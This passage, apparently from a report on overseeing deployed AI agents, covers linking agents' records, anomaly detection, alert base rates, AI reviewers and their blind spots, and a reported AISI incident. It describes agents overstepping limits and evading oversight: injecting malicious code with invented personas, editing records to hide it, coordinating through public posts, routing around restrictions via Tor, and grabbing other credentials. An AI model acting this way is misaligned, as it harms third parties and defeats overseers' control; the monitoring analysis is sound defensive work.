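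The new rule may not last in its present form. The bureau is taking comments for 60 days, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has the authority to issue all of it. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export regulations, and the bill that would have expanded its powers, the Remote Access Security Act, has not become law. The Cloud Security Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

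None of this would help much in tracing the three unexplained GPU-hours. The new rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the research company's 130 GPU-hours a day amount to between five and six GPUs running around the clock. The company's provider also knows who the customer is, and only the company can find the run that used the hours.

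### Harm that uses few resources

The most serious event in the research company's records so far used almost no computing resources. The script that downloaded the unlicensed price files finished in 48 seconds, so metering computing time would not have distinguished it from any other short command. Sending a confidential document to the wrong person takes even less computing time. As models become more efficient, an agent can do more of this kind of harm for the same money.

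But heavy use is often legitimate. In the reconciliation, 27 of the 30 missing GPU-hours went to retries, idle machines and ordinary sub-agents. If an analyst reasonably asks for 40 countries instead of four, consumption may rise tenfold. The section on alerts covers gradual rises, which are harder to judge than sudden ones.

Agents can also use resources that somebody else pays for. The company's faulty script put its load on the statistics office's servers, and OpenAI's agents stored a spreadsheet on a public file host. An agent might also collect free trials or use a stolen cloud key, which would bill the key's owner for the hours. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* describes the related problem of customers who divide their work among several accounts or providers, so no single provider sees the total. The research company can detect some of its agents' use of outside resources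 from its firewall log, which should show them contacting any cloud service that does not bill the company.

A budget cap is still useful because it stops an agent that gets stuck in a loop or rents machines without releasing them. But the company should check how quickly the cap takes effect. If the provider updates its usage figures once an hour, an agent that rents 50 GPUs at $3 an hour each can spend $150 before the cap stops it.

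The cap also limits only what the company pays. If writing and sending an email takes 5,000 tokens at $1 per million, each email costs half a cent, and a run with a $5 budget can send a thousand. Lowering the budget to 50 cents would stop much of the useful work and still allow a hundred emails. The company needs separate limits on actions that could hurt somebody, such as ten external emails or one new account per run.

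## Linking records across agents, accounts and time

Several runs can together cause harm that a limit on each run would not prevent. To find such cases, the research company has to connect records from different runs. It can treat its logs as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). The nodes are runs, credentials, accounts, hosts, files and payees. Each edge records a use, payment or message, such as a run using a credential or sending a message to another run. Each edge should also include the time of the event and a reference to its log entry, so that an investigator can check it.

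### Three runs and one account

The script in the van-price run uploaded its merged price table to a public file-sharing site. Suppose two later runs used the same account on that site.

| Date | Run | Task | What the run did with the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | run-48213 | Update the van prices | Uploaded the table and created a link that expired after two days |
| 17 September | run-78406 | Repair broken links in old reports | Replaced the expired link with a permanent one |
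| 21 September | run-118950 | Answer an enquiry from a dealers' association | Emailed the permanent link to the association |

A reviewer who read only one of these runs would probably see nothing wrong, but together the runs gave an outsider lasting access to data the company had bought under a licence, along with prices for eight countries it had no licence for.

None of the three runs started another, and their tasks came from different people over a week. But in the graph, the file-sharing account has an edge to each run, so an investigator who starts from the account finds all three. A value that links records in this way is called a selector. Keys, network addresses, payees and file fingerprints can also be selectors. The investigator can then continue from run-118950 to the association's email address, and then to any other run that wrote to it.

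### Do two records refer to the same actor?

Selectors are often missing or ambiguous. An actor may use several accounts or share one with others. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records refer to the same actor. The standard method comes from a 1969 paper by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter on matching records of people across separate files.

The method needs two probabilities for each field that the records have in common: m, the chance that the field agrees when the records truly match, and u, the chance that it agrees when they don't. A field that agrees adds a weight of log₂(m/u) to the evidence for a match, and one that disagrees adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. The weights are in bits, and each bit doubles the odds of a match.

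Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 runs in one day, some runs lack their parent run's ID, and the company wants to know which runs the same actor directed. The runs form about 50 million pairs. If 500 of those pairs are matches, the odds that a random pair matches are 1 to 100,000. Now suppose two runs agree on three fields.

| Field | m | u | m/u | Weight in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same key | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 9,000 | 13.14 |
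| Same cloud address range | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Same client software | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.93 |
| All three | | | 68,400 | about 16.1 |

Multiplying the prior odds by 68,400 gives odds of 0.684 to 1, so the match probability is 0.684/1.684, or about 41%.

Only about 41% of the pairs that agree on all three fields, including the secret key, are true matches, because other pairs are so much more numerous. Of the 500 true matches, 342 agree on all three fields (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95). Only one in 100,000 of the 50 million other pairs does (0.0001 × 0.2 × 0.5), but that still makes 500 pairs, so true matches are 342 out of 842. Very little carelessness is enough to produce a u of one in 10,000 for the key. If people copied one key into a hundred unrelated runs, those runs alone would form 4,950 pairs with the same key, or about one in 10,000 of the 50 million.

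The key is much weaker evidence if many runs use it. If half of all runs share it, u is 0.5, because an unrelated run has a 50% chance of having it too. The weight then falls from 13.14 bits to log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, and the match probability drops to about one in 7,300. The company should therefore calculate u separately for each key, from the number of runs that used it.

Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds. Pairs above the upper one become links, pairs below the lower one become non-links, and a person reviews the rest. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that, for given error rates, this rule sends as few pairs as possible to review. A pair at 41% would go to a reviewer, who could look for further evidence. If both runs had also paid the same obscure payee, and agreement on that payee had an m of 0.5 and a u of 0.01, the probability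 would rise to 97%. Choosing the thresholds still takes some judgement, as *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) points out.

### When the evidence overlaps

Adding the weights is valid only if the fields are independent among true matches and, separately, among non-matches. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) notes that Fellegi and Sunter assumed this when they estimated m and u. The assumption is doubtful here. If every machine in the cloud address range started from the same disk image, which included the client software, two runs in that range would always have the same software. Matching software would then add no evidence once the range agreed. Removing its 0.93 bits would lower the match probability from 41% to 26%. *Analysis of Linked Files* lists extensions of the method that model such dependence, but they need more data.

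The pairs are also not independent. If A matches B and B matches C, then A and C should match too, but a program that judges each pair separately can accept the first two matches and reject the third. *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (2017) similarly notes that after a few comparisons, the result of the next one is often already known.

In most uses nobody knows which pairs match, so statisticians infer m and u from the pattern of agreements, as *Fast Bayesian Record Linkage With Record-Specific Disagreement Parameters* (2020) describes. Most of the research company's runs have a recorded parent, so it can instead measure how often related and unrelated runs agree and apply those figures to the runs with missing parents. The figures could still be inaccurate for those runs if they are unusual in other ways.

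### How far to follow a link

Once the graph exists, an investigator can start from a suspicious account and use contact chaining. This collects everything linked to the account, then everything linked to those nodes, and so on. Each step is called a hop.

The number of nodes grows very quickly with each hop. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used contact chaining on Americans' telephone records and could go up to three hops from an approved number. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) calculates that if each number has 75 new contacts, two hops reach 5,625 numbers and three reach more than 420,000. At that rate, 300 starting numbers, about as many as the NSA used in 2012, would bring in records involving more than 120 million numbers.

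Agents' graphs grow unevenly because a few nodes have a huge number of edges. The file-sharing account leads to three runs. The vendor key leads to every run that used it, possibly tens of thousands, most of them unrelated to the complaint. The company could stop following links at any node with more than 50 edges unless the investigator has a reason to continue, but an actor who uses only widely shared keys would then be hard to find this way.

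Connected components extend the search to any number of hops. A program puts two nodes in the same group if any path joins them. This can reveal a group even when there is no suspect to start from, but one false match can merge unrelated groups. Suppose 300 runs belong to one client's project and 500 to another's, with no true link between them. A single false match between a run in each project creates one group of 800 and falsely links 150,000 pairs of runs (300 × 500). If the company then suspends the whole group because of a problem in the smaller project, it also stops 500 unrelated runs.

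Such mistakes are almost certain at this scale. With 50 million pairs a day, even a test that wrongly matches one unrelated pair in a million would produce 50 false links daily. The company can reduce the damage by requiring two independent links before it merges groups. It can also remove the weakest links one at a time and check whether a group splits. Two groups joined only by a single 41% match should stay separate until someone has checked that match.

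### Central nodes, communities and timing

Centrality measures rank nodes by their position in the graph. *The application of network analysis to criminal intelligence* (Sparrow, 1991) compared six of them for police work. Degree counts a node's direct links. In the research company's graph, it would put the company's card and the vendor key at the top, so an investigator would learn nothing new. Betweenness counts how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through a given node. If the investigator sets aside the widely shared nodes, every path between the three file-sharing runs goes through their common account, so that account has a high betweenness score for a node with only three links.

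The ranking can reflect the investigation more than the actors. Sparrow warns that the people with the highest degree tend to be those the police know most about. If the police then watch those people more closely, they find more links, which makes the ranking seem even better supported. The same could happen at the company if it keeps full records only for agents that have caused trouble before.

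Rankings can also change when a few more links are discovered. *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells* (Krebs, 2002) used newspaper reports to map the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 and their known contacts, 37 people in all. Mohamed Atta, widely regarded as the leader, ranked first on degree, but Nawaf Alhazmi was narrowly ahead of him on betweenness, 0.334 to 0.318. Krebs knew that his map lacked some people and ties, and he cautioned that one new tie could change who ranked first.

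Community detection looks for sets of nodes with more links to each other than to the rest of the graph. It can suggest that some runs are cooperating although nobody assigned them to the same job. The usual error is to treat a group as proof of cooperation. Runs for the same client visit the same sites and buy from the same vendors, so they form a community without any contact between them. Most of these algorithms also return some grouping even if the links are random. Maximizing modularity, a common score for groupings, tends to merge small groups into larger ones in a big graph, so it could easily miss a group of three runs.

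Timing correlation can link accounts that share no selector. Suppose two accounts each log in ten times a day at random moments. A given login by one has a 0.7% chance of falling within 30 seconds of a login by the other, and the chance that five of the ten do so is about four in a billion. Repeated coincidences can therefore be strong evidence of a link, but this calculation assumes random times. Two unrelated agents that start every hour on the hour will coincide all day, as will agents that respond to the same news or recover from the same network failure. A single coincidence is very weak evidence at the research company, where a new run starts about every nine seconds.

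### Tracing causes through files and messages

An edge in an ordinary link graph shows that a run used an account, but not what effect that use had. Provenance graphs, which security specialists use to investigate intrusions, give each edge a direction. If one program writes a file and another later reads it, information may have flowed from the first to the second. An investigator can follow the edges backwards from the damage to its probable origin, or forwards from the origin to everything it may have affected. In the file-sharing case, the graph would show that run-78406 created the link that run-118950 sent. Two runs that merely used the same account would have no such path between them. The labels that AgentLoupe passes from model exchanges to files are one way to build such a graph for agents.

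The main problem is that possible influences multiply, which security researchers call dependency explosion. If a program reads 200 files and writes 100, the log usually doesn't show which inputs affected which outputs, so the graph has to include 20,000 possible influences. Agents make this worse because the software normally sends the model the whole conversation so far at each step, so anything the agent read earlier might have affected what it did next. Such a graph is useful for ruling out causes, since an action cannot depend on a file the agent had not yet opened. It is less useful for working out which of the 50 web pages the agent had already read influenced the action.

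### What police and intelligence agencies learned

Police and intelligence analysts have used most of these methods on people, with mixed results. Sparrow identified three difficulties besides the size of the databases. Criminal records are incomplete, and the gaps are not random, because investigators record what they already suspect. Analysts also lack a clear rule for whom to include, since important criminals often have ties to several organisations. Finally, the networks change constantly, so Sparrow wanted links to show when a relationship grew or faded.

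The hijackers' network shows why the timing of links matters. Counting only long-standing ties, Krebs found that two hijackers were 4.75 steps apart on average. Meetings added six temporary links and cut the average to 2.79. Leaving those links off a map would make the group look badly coordinated, but showing them as permanent would hide how little contact its members normally had. Krebs could map the network only because he knew the 19 names. He considered it much harder to discover a covert network before it acts, and he warned against guilt by association, since knowing a terrorist may justify an investigation but is not proof of guilt.

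Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, distinguish two ways to use linked records. Subject-based analysis starts with a known person or thing and follows its connections. Pattern-based analysis searches everyone's records for behaviour that resembles a model of the crime. They favour subject-based analysis and cite the September 11 hijackers, who shared addresses, a payment card, a phone number and a frequent-flyer number. US authorities already knew that two of the hijackers had links to al-Qaeda. Jonas and Harper think a determined search for those two could have exposed others.

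They object to pattern searches because terrorist attacks are too rare and too varied to provide a reliable model, whereas credit card fraud supplies thousands of examples a year. They describe how, after the September 11 attacks, the owner of a data company tried to identify people with suspicious characteristics. His list of the 1,200 greatest threats contained five of the hijackers, so more than 99% of the names were wrong, even though he already knew who had carried out the attacks.

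Hindsight also makes the subject-based method look better than it is. The hijackers' shared cards and addresses look incriminating now, but millions of families share both. In Fellegi and Sunter's terms, Jonas and Harper show that agreement was common among the hijackers (a high m) but give no figure for how common it was among everyone else (u). The links were useful because two of the men were already suspects. Jonas worked in IBM's entity analytics group, so he had a professional interest in the approach he recommended. Taipale (2007) disputed Jonas and Harper's conclusion in testimony to the US Senate and argued that counterterrorism needs predictive tools.

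The NSA's telephone programme is a better test because the Oversight Board could see classified evidence about its results. The programme collected nearly all the call records of certain telephone companies, but its method was subject-based, because an analyst could start only from a number that an official had approved on reasonable suspicion. The Board found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years it had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. It also supplied leads about known suspects' contacts, but these largely duplicated what the FBI was collecting by other means.

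The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later noted that the USA Freedom Act had effectively ended the programme by barring bulk collection under that power. The programme's results show that holding almost everybody's records added little for investigators who could already request the records of particular suspects, though they don't show that contact chaining is useless. A company that already logs its own agents faces a somewhat different choice, but it can still follow the more successful practice of starting from a specific lead, such as the vendor's complaint or the three unexplained GPU-hours, before it searches the whole graph for unusual patterns.

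### Graph methods applied to agents' traces

In 2025, researchers began applying graph methods to agents' own records. *SentinelAgent* (2025) represents the interactions in a multi-agent system as a graph and checks single nodes, edges and whole paths for suspicious activity. A path can be suspicious even if every step on it is acceptable, as in the file-sharing case. A language model oversees the agents as they work and can intervene. The system is meant to detect collusion between agents as well as attacks on a single agent.

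*TraceAegis* (2025) applies an approach from intrusion detection to the sequence of an agent's tool calls. It summarises thousands of normal sequences into rules about the order and meaning of the steps, then flags a run whose steps are out of order, or are in order but do not make sense together. For example, if a refund agent normally checks a purchase before it pays, a refund without a check would break the order rule, and a refund for a different purchase from the one checked would break the meaning rule. The researchers tested the method on their own benchmark and on traces from simulated attacks at a technology company.

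Other work suggests that the choice of edges matters more than how sophisticated the algorithm is. *GRADE* (2026) distinguishes the record of which agent acted, and in what order, from the record of what each step depended on. Ordinary tracing tools supply the order of events with little extra work, but *GRADE* reports that this order lacks the signal needed to judge reliability. On its agent runs, neural networks designed for graphs did worse than a small set of simple measurements taken from the graph. The comparison does not establish why, but it is a reason for the research company to try simple counts, such as how many runs share an account, before buying anything more elaborate.

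*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) offers the broadest comparison, covering 25 detection methods, including several based on graphs. The researchers built 200 tasks in the style of escape rooms, each with one or more puzzles, and had teams of agents attempt them using five models, which produced 5,200 traces. Every step had a known correct answer, so a program could label it right or wrong without a human judge. They tested the detection methods on 17,180 steps, about a fifth of which were wrong.

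The methods relied heavily on labelled examples of errors, and their performance varied with the model behind the agents. A detector that the research company tuned this year might therefore get worse when the company changes models. Errors that started a chain of later errors were among the hardest to detect. This is a serious weakness, because investigators usually most want to find the origin of a problem. Checking only the outcome would not help much with some of the other errors, since between 8% and 30% of errors, depending on the model, occurred in puzzles that the agents went on to solve.

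These errors were honest mistakes in tasks with one right answer, and they were common. Deliberate misuse is likely to be far rarer, and an agent or user who wants to avoid detection may imitate normal work. The studies also mostly examine systems whose records already identify the agent behind each step. They provide little evidence about linking runs across accounts or companies, where the investigator must establish who acted before analysing the graph.

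### What is different about agents

Copies of an agent are much more alike than people are. If 200 agents use the same model, instructions and software, they will tend to visit the same sites, write similar messages and make similar mistakes. A match on such traits is therefore weak evidence that two runs belong together. In the worked example, if unrelated runs had the same client software 95% of the time instead of 50%, m and u would be equal and the software's weight would be zero. Other customers may also use the same agent product, so the copies may not all belong to one company.

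This undermines a technique that Sparrow proposed for finding aliases. If two names never appear together but are linked to many of the same people, they may belong to the same person. Two different people would be very unlikely to show this pattern, but it is normal for two copies of a research agent that work on similar questions. An investigator would have to ignore the sites that every copy visits and look for unusual links that two runs share, such as a payee that no other run has used.

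Agents can also open new accounts easily. Opening 50 accounts takes a person an evening, but an agent can fill in the forms during other work. If an actor usually changes keys between runs, the chance m that two of its runs share a key might fall from 0.9 to 0.1. A shared key would still be good evidence of a match, worth about 10 bits. But most true matches would no longer share a key, and two different keys would count against a match by only 0.15 bits. Outsiders such as the data vendor then have to depend on things that are harder to replace, such as a payment card, a verified phone number or the source of a wallet's money. Grouping by the source of money can mislead in the ways already described for blockchain addresses.

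Unlike the police, the deployer can record links as they arise. When its own software starts the runs, it can give each one its own key and always log the parent. It would then know whether one agent directed two runs inside the company, instead of relying on a 41% guess. Entity resolution would be needed mainly for exceptions, such as the sub-agents without run numbers in the GPU reconciliation.

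Sparrow's warning about gaps applies to these few exceptions too, because a run that avoids the gateway, by accident or design, is more likely than most to have done something nobody approved. The company can treat a missing parent number as a reason to examine a run, even if the run has no suspicious links.

The deployer's graph also covers only its own systems. The research company can see that run-118950 emailed a link to the dealers' association, but not whether the association forwarded it. The file-sharing site can see who opened the link, but not that three different runs handled it. The two companies can join their records only if both kept a common selector, such as the link's address or the login times, and are willing to compare records, as OpenAI and Hugging Face had to do after the July intrusion.

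## Deciding what should raise an alert

The vendor's complaint gave the research company a place to start searching, but it came three weeks late, and most misconduct by agents would produce no complaint. To find problems sooner, the company needs software that flags a few of its 10,000 daily runs. The software can apply fixed rules, compare each run with normal activity, or have another AI model review what the agents do.

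| Method | Catches | Costs | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Actions that somebody listed in advance, such as reading a file of passwords | Very little to run; people must keep the list up to date | Anything not on the list; misuse of permitted tools and sites |
| Statistical detection | Runs or totals that differ from past ones, or that resemble known failures | A good record of past activity; time spent on harmless oddities | Harm that looks like ordinary work |
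| Review by an AI model | Actions that go beyond the user's request, even if nobody listed them | A model call for each action or run | Actions for which the reviewer wrongly infers permission |

Rules are the natural starting point because their alerts show a reviewer what to check, such as a payment that broke a $50 limit. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calls this approach signature detection and notes that it has difficulty with attacks nobody has seen before. AgentSpy's rules missed the Git setting and would have missed the unlicensed price downloads. A rule that compared each file's country with the run's permission would have caught the downloads, but the company would probably have thought of it only after the complaint.

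### Why unusual activity is a poor guide to harm

Anomaly detection is meant to catch what the rules miss by learning what normal activity looks like and flagging whatever differs. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators rarely used it, although researchers had published many such systems. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding something new. Treating everything unfamiliar as an attack works only if the examples cover all normal activity, which they never do on an open network.

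Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that mistakes are more serious in intrusion detection than in most uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, while each false alarm takes up an analyst's time. If an alert only marks activity as unusual, the analyst still has to work out whether it matters. They recommended choosing a narrow, well-understood target instead of searching for anything odd.

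Their argument applies strongly to research agents, whose job includes finding sites that no earlier run has visited. It applies less to an agent that updates the same table from the same six sites every month, because a visit to a seventh site is worth checking.

Results on agents' traces fit this pattern. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reviews several detectors and reports that *TraceAegis*, which checks the order and meaning of tool calls, scored above 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alerts that were correct. But somebody has to supply labelled templates for each scenario, which is easier for a refund agent than for one that answers any question an analyst asks. Another detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, flagged 66.7% of harmless traces. At that rate, the research company would get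 more than 6,600 false alerts a day.

A statistical detector can do well when it has many examples of the problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested detectors on false successes, in which an agent claims to have finished a task but hasn't. One detector used only word frequencies and a set of decision trees. When each method could flag a tenth of the runs, this detector found 72% of the false successes. The best AI reviewer found 13%, barely better than the roughly 10% that random flagging would have found. The simple detector was also more than 3,000 times faster.

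Half of the runs the detector flagged were false alarms, even though false successes were common (the reported figures imply about 7% of runs). A detector for harm that occurs in one run in 10,000 would have far fewer examples to learn from, and far more harmless runs to flag by mistake for each harmful one.

### Review by another AI model

An AI reviewer can compare an action with what the user asked for, which neither a spending limit nor a count of past visits can do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. Reading files and editing the user's own project need no review. For other actions, a fast first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check that reasons step by step re-examines whatever the first one flagged.

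| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The second comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might interpret "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

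Anthropic gives the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but leaves out the agent's explanations and the tool results. The agent therefore can't talk the reviewer into approving something, and hostile text on a web page can't reach the reviewer directly. But the reviewer may be unable to trace where a detail came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

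Vague requests seem to be much harder. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review* summarises a test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, such as cleaning up branches or cancelling a job. Auto mode missed 81% of 142 dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. The published percentages imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the reviewer, because they were kinds of action that need no review. An AI model supplied most of the labels for what counted as dangerous, so the exact figures may be somewhat inaccurate.

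General-purpose models also have trouble judging whole runs. In *TrajAD* (2026), they struggled to tell normal runs from runs that had been correct until researchers altered a step and let an agent continue from the error. The researchers therefore trained a specialised model, which is designed to check a run while it is under way and halt it before the next step. However, inserted errors may be unlike those that agents make on their own.

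### One harmful run among 10,000

Suppose one of the company's 10,000 daily runs is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag about 100 harmless runs a day and catch the harmful one on nine days out of ten, so fewer than one alert in a hundred will be for a harmful run.

If p is the share of runs that are harmful, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless runs it flags, then Bayes' theorem gives

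share of alerts that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.0001 and d = 0.9, the result depends almost entirely on f. The last column assumes that a person needs 15 minutes for each alert.

| False-alarm rate f | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8% | 2.7 hours |
| 0.01% | 1 | 47% | Half an hour |

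Catching every harmful run instead of 90% would raise the figure in the first row only from 0.9% to 1%. People tend to overlook the base rate, here one harmful run in 10,000, when they judge such a test. Axelsson worked through the same problem for a small computer network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. A detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real.

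The company also has to check whether a quoted rate is per action or per run. Anthropic's 0.4% is per action. If it held for all 400,000 of the company's daily tool calls, the reviewer would wrongly block 1,600 of them. With 40 calls in a run, about 15% of harmless runs would have at least one action blocked.

Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to prove. AgentSpy raised no false alarms in 32 test runs, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 9%, which would mean 900 false alerts a day. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, the company would need about 30,000 harmless runs without a false alarm. The company has that many runs every three days, but someone would have to confirm that they were harmless.

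### What reviewers do with a hundred alerts

Reviewing 100 alerts at 15 minutes each would occupy three people full time, and they would almost never find anything. Drawing on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, Axelsson judged that most people would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. The 47% in the last row of the table is therefore close to the minimum acceptable for alerts that go straight to a person.

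Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on this kind of fatigue. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the vendor replaced one approval request with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

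The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than engineers who were. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. But the steep decline within sessions compares testers with other testers. The testers added little to the AI reviewer's work, since they stopped only six commands that it had allowed.

A lower alert threshold can therefore reduce the number of harmful runs that people stop. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) builds this effect into a simulation, with a reviewer who is reliable up to a set number of cases, after which reliability falls to as little as 20%. The paper presents this as a model of a known problem and did not test it on people, so the company would have to measure how many cases its own reviewers can handle before they begin to tire.

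OpenAI appears to have kept alerts about its internal coding agents to a manageable number. IT Brief UK reports that an AI monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or six or seven a day, and none at the highest level. OpenAI staff triggered many of these alerts by deliberately testing the system. A low count is useful only if the monitor misses little, and the count doesn't measure that.

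### Small rises that last

The detectors described so far check one run or action at a time. Some problems appear only as a small, persistent change, such as when an agent starts making a few unnecessary requests every day.

Suppose an agent normally sends 100 requests a day to a public database, and the company sets an alert at 130. If the average rises to 110 and daily counts stay close to it, the agent never triggers the alert, however long the rise lasts.

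A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses. Each day, the company takes the number of requests, subtracts the normal 100 and an allowance of 5 for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, it starts again from zero. In symbols, where x is the day's count,

new total = max(0, old total + x − 100 − 5).

The company raises an alert when the total reaches 50. At a steady 110 requests, the total grows by 5 a day and reaches 50 on the tenth day. Real counts vary, but the result can be the same:

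| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 112 | 103 | 118 | 109 | 107 | 121 | 99 | 114 | 110 | 107 |
| Running total | 7 | 5 | 18 | 22 | 24 | 40 | 34 | 43 | 48 | 50 |

No day in the table comes close to 130. The method also gives an estimate of when the change began. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) uses the first day after the total was last at zero, which here is day 1. An investigator can then look for a new instruction or software version from about that date.

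The allowance is half the rise that the company wants to detect. No other method with the same frequency of false alarms detects a rise of that size faster, on average, than the CUSUM. This isn't true for a large, sudden jump, so Bourazas recommends running a fixed limit alongside the CUSUM.

The CUSUM occasionally raises an alert when nothing has changed. If the daily count has a standard deviation of 10, about two days in three fall between 90 and 110. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives figures for this case. The CUSUM takes 10.4 days on average to detect the rise. The fixed limit takes 43.9 days, because it detects the rise only when a single day's count happens to exceed it. With no rise, a CUSUM that watches for changes in both directions gives a false alarm every 465 days on average, and one that watches only for rises gives one about every 930 days.

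With a threshold of 50, each agent's CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 1,000 days, so the company, which has 200 agents, sees one about every five days. Lowering the threshold to 35 cuts the average detection time to about seven days, but each agent then gives a false alarm every 200 days, so the company sees one a day. These figures assume that each day is independent. If busy days tend to follow one another, the interval for each agent can shrink from 200 days to 38, according to Bourazas, which would give the company about five false alarms a day.

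The company can avoid some false alarms by measuring requests per run, so that a busy month for the analysts doesn't look like a change in the agents. It should also avoid recalculating "normal" from the most recent weeks, because a slow enough rise would raise the baseline too. Axelsson warned that an attacker could deliberately shift a detector's baseline this way.

### Warning signs specific to agents

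Some signs depend on how agents work, and each has an innocent explanation that a reviewer should check first.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Trying another route after a refusal | The agent found a legitimate alternative source | Whether it still sought the thing it had been refused |
| Contacting hosts unrelated to the task | A web page or software package loaded them automatically | Which program made the connection, and what it sent |
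| Using a credential that was not issued to the run | The user pointed the agent to it, or all runs share it | Who supplied the credential and what it was for |
| Many runs converging on one place | Copies of one agent found the same useful page | Whether the runs only read the page or also left something there |

The van-price agent was sensible to try a dealers' association after a marketplace refused its connection. Disguising itself and returning to the marketplace would have been different. In an internal example from Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The new route had the same purpose but would have exposed the report to everyone.

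Contact with unrelated hosts is the weakest of these signs, because opening one news page can make a browser contact dozens of advertising and statistics services that the agent didn't choose. A connection that sends out 45 MB deserves more attention than one that fetches an image.

An agent's use of someone else's credentials is stronger evidence if each run has its own. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent got a login error and searched settings files for other access tokens. It was probably trying to finish its task, but those tokens might have been meant for something else. This sign would be useless at the research company, because all 200 agents share the vendor key. The company could also place a decoy key in a settings file. No task would require that key, so any attempt to use it would be worth examining, though the agent may only be trying every key it finds.

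The company's agents can converge on the same page without communicating, because they share a model and receive similar search results. For example, if 50 runs open the statistics office's new table within an hour, the office has probably just published it. But if several runs post to the same page and later runs act on what they find there, the agents are exchanging information through a channel that nobody gave them.

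### What the UK AI Security Institute noticed

Most of these signs appeared in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents based on seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

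In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages with accounts and instructions that other agents later found and used. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that the agents met in a shared repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and exchange code.

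AISI's general security monitoring raised the alert on the morning of 28 July, when it detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* notes that the Tor traffic looked strange because the agents already had legitimate internet access. Staff began reviewing the run within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved.

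The hour started at the alert, but the activity had started on 25 July. For up to three days, the agents' posts and messages triggered no alert, perhaps because programming agents ordinarily use GitHub and file-transfer services. The activity might have continued for longer if the agent had not used Tor. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the actions sooner, and AISI is now adding it, along with tighter network controls.

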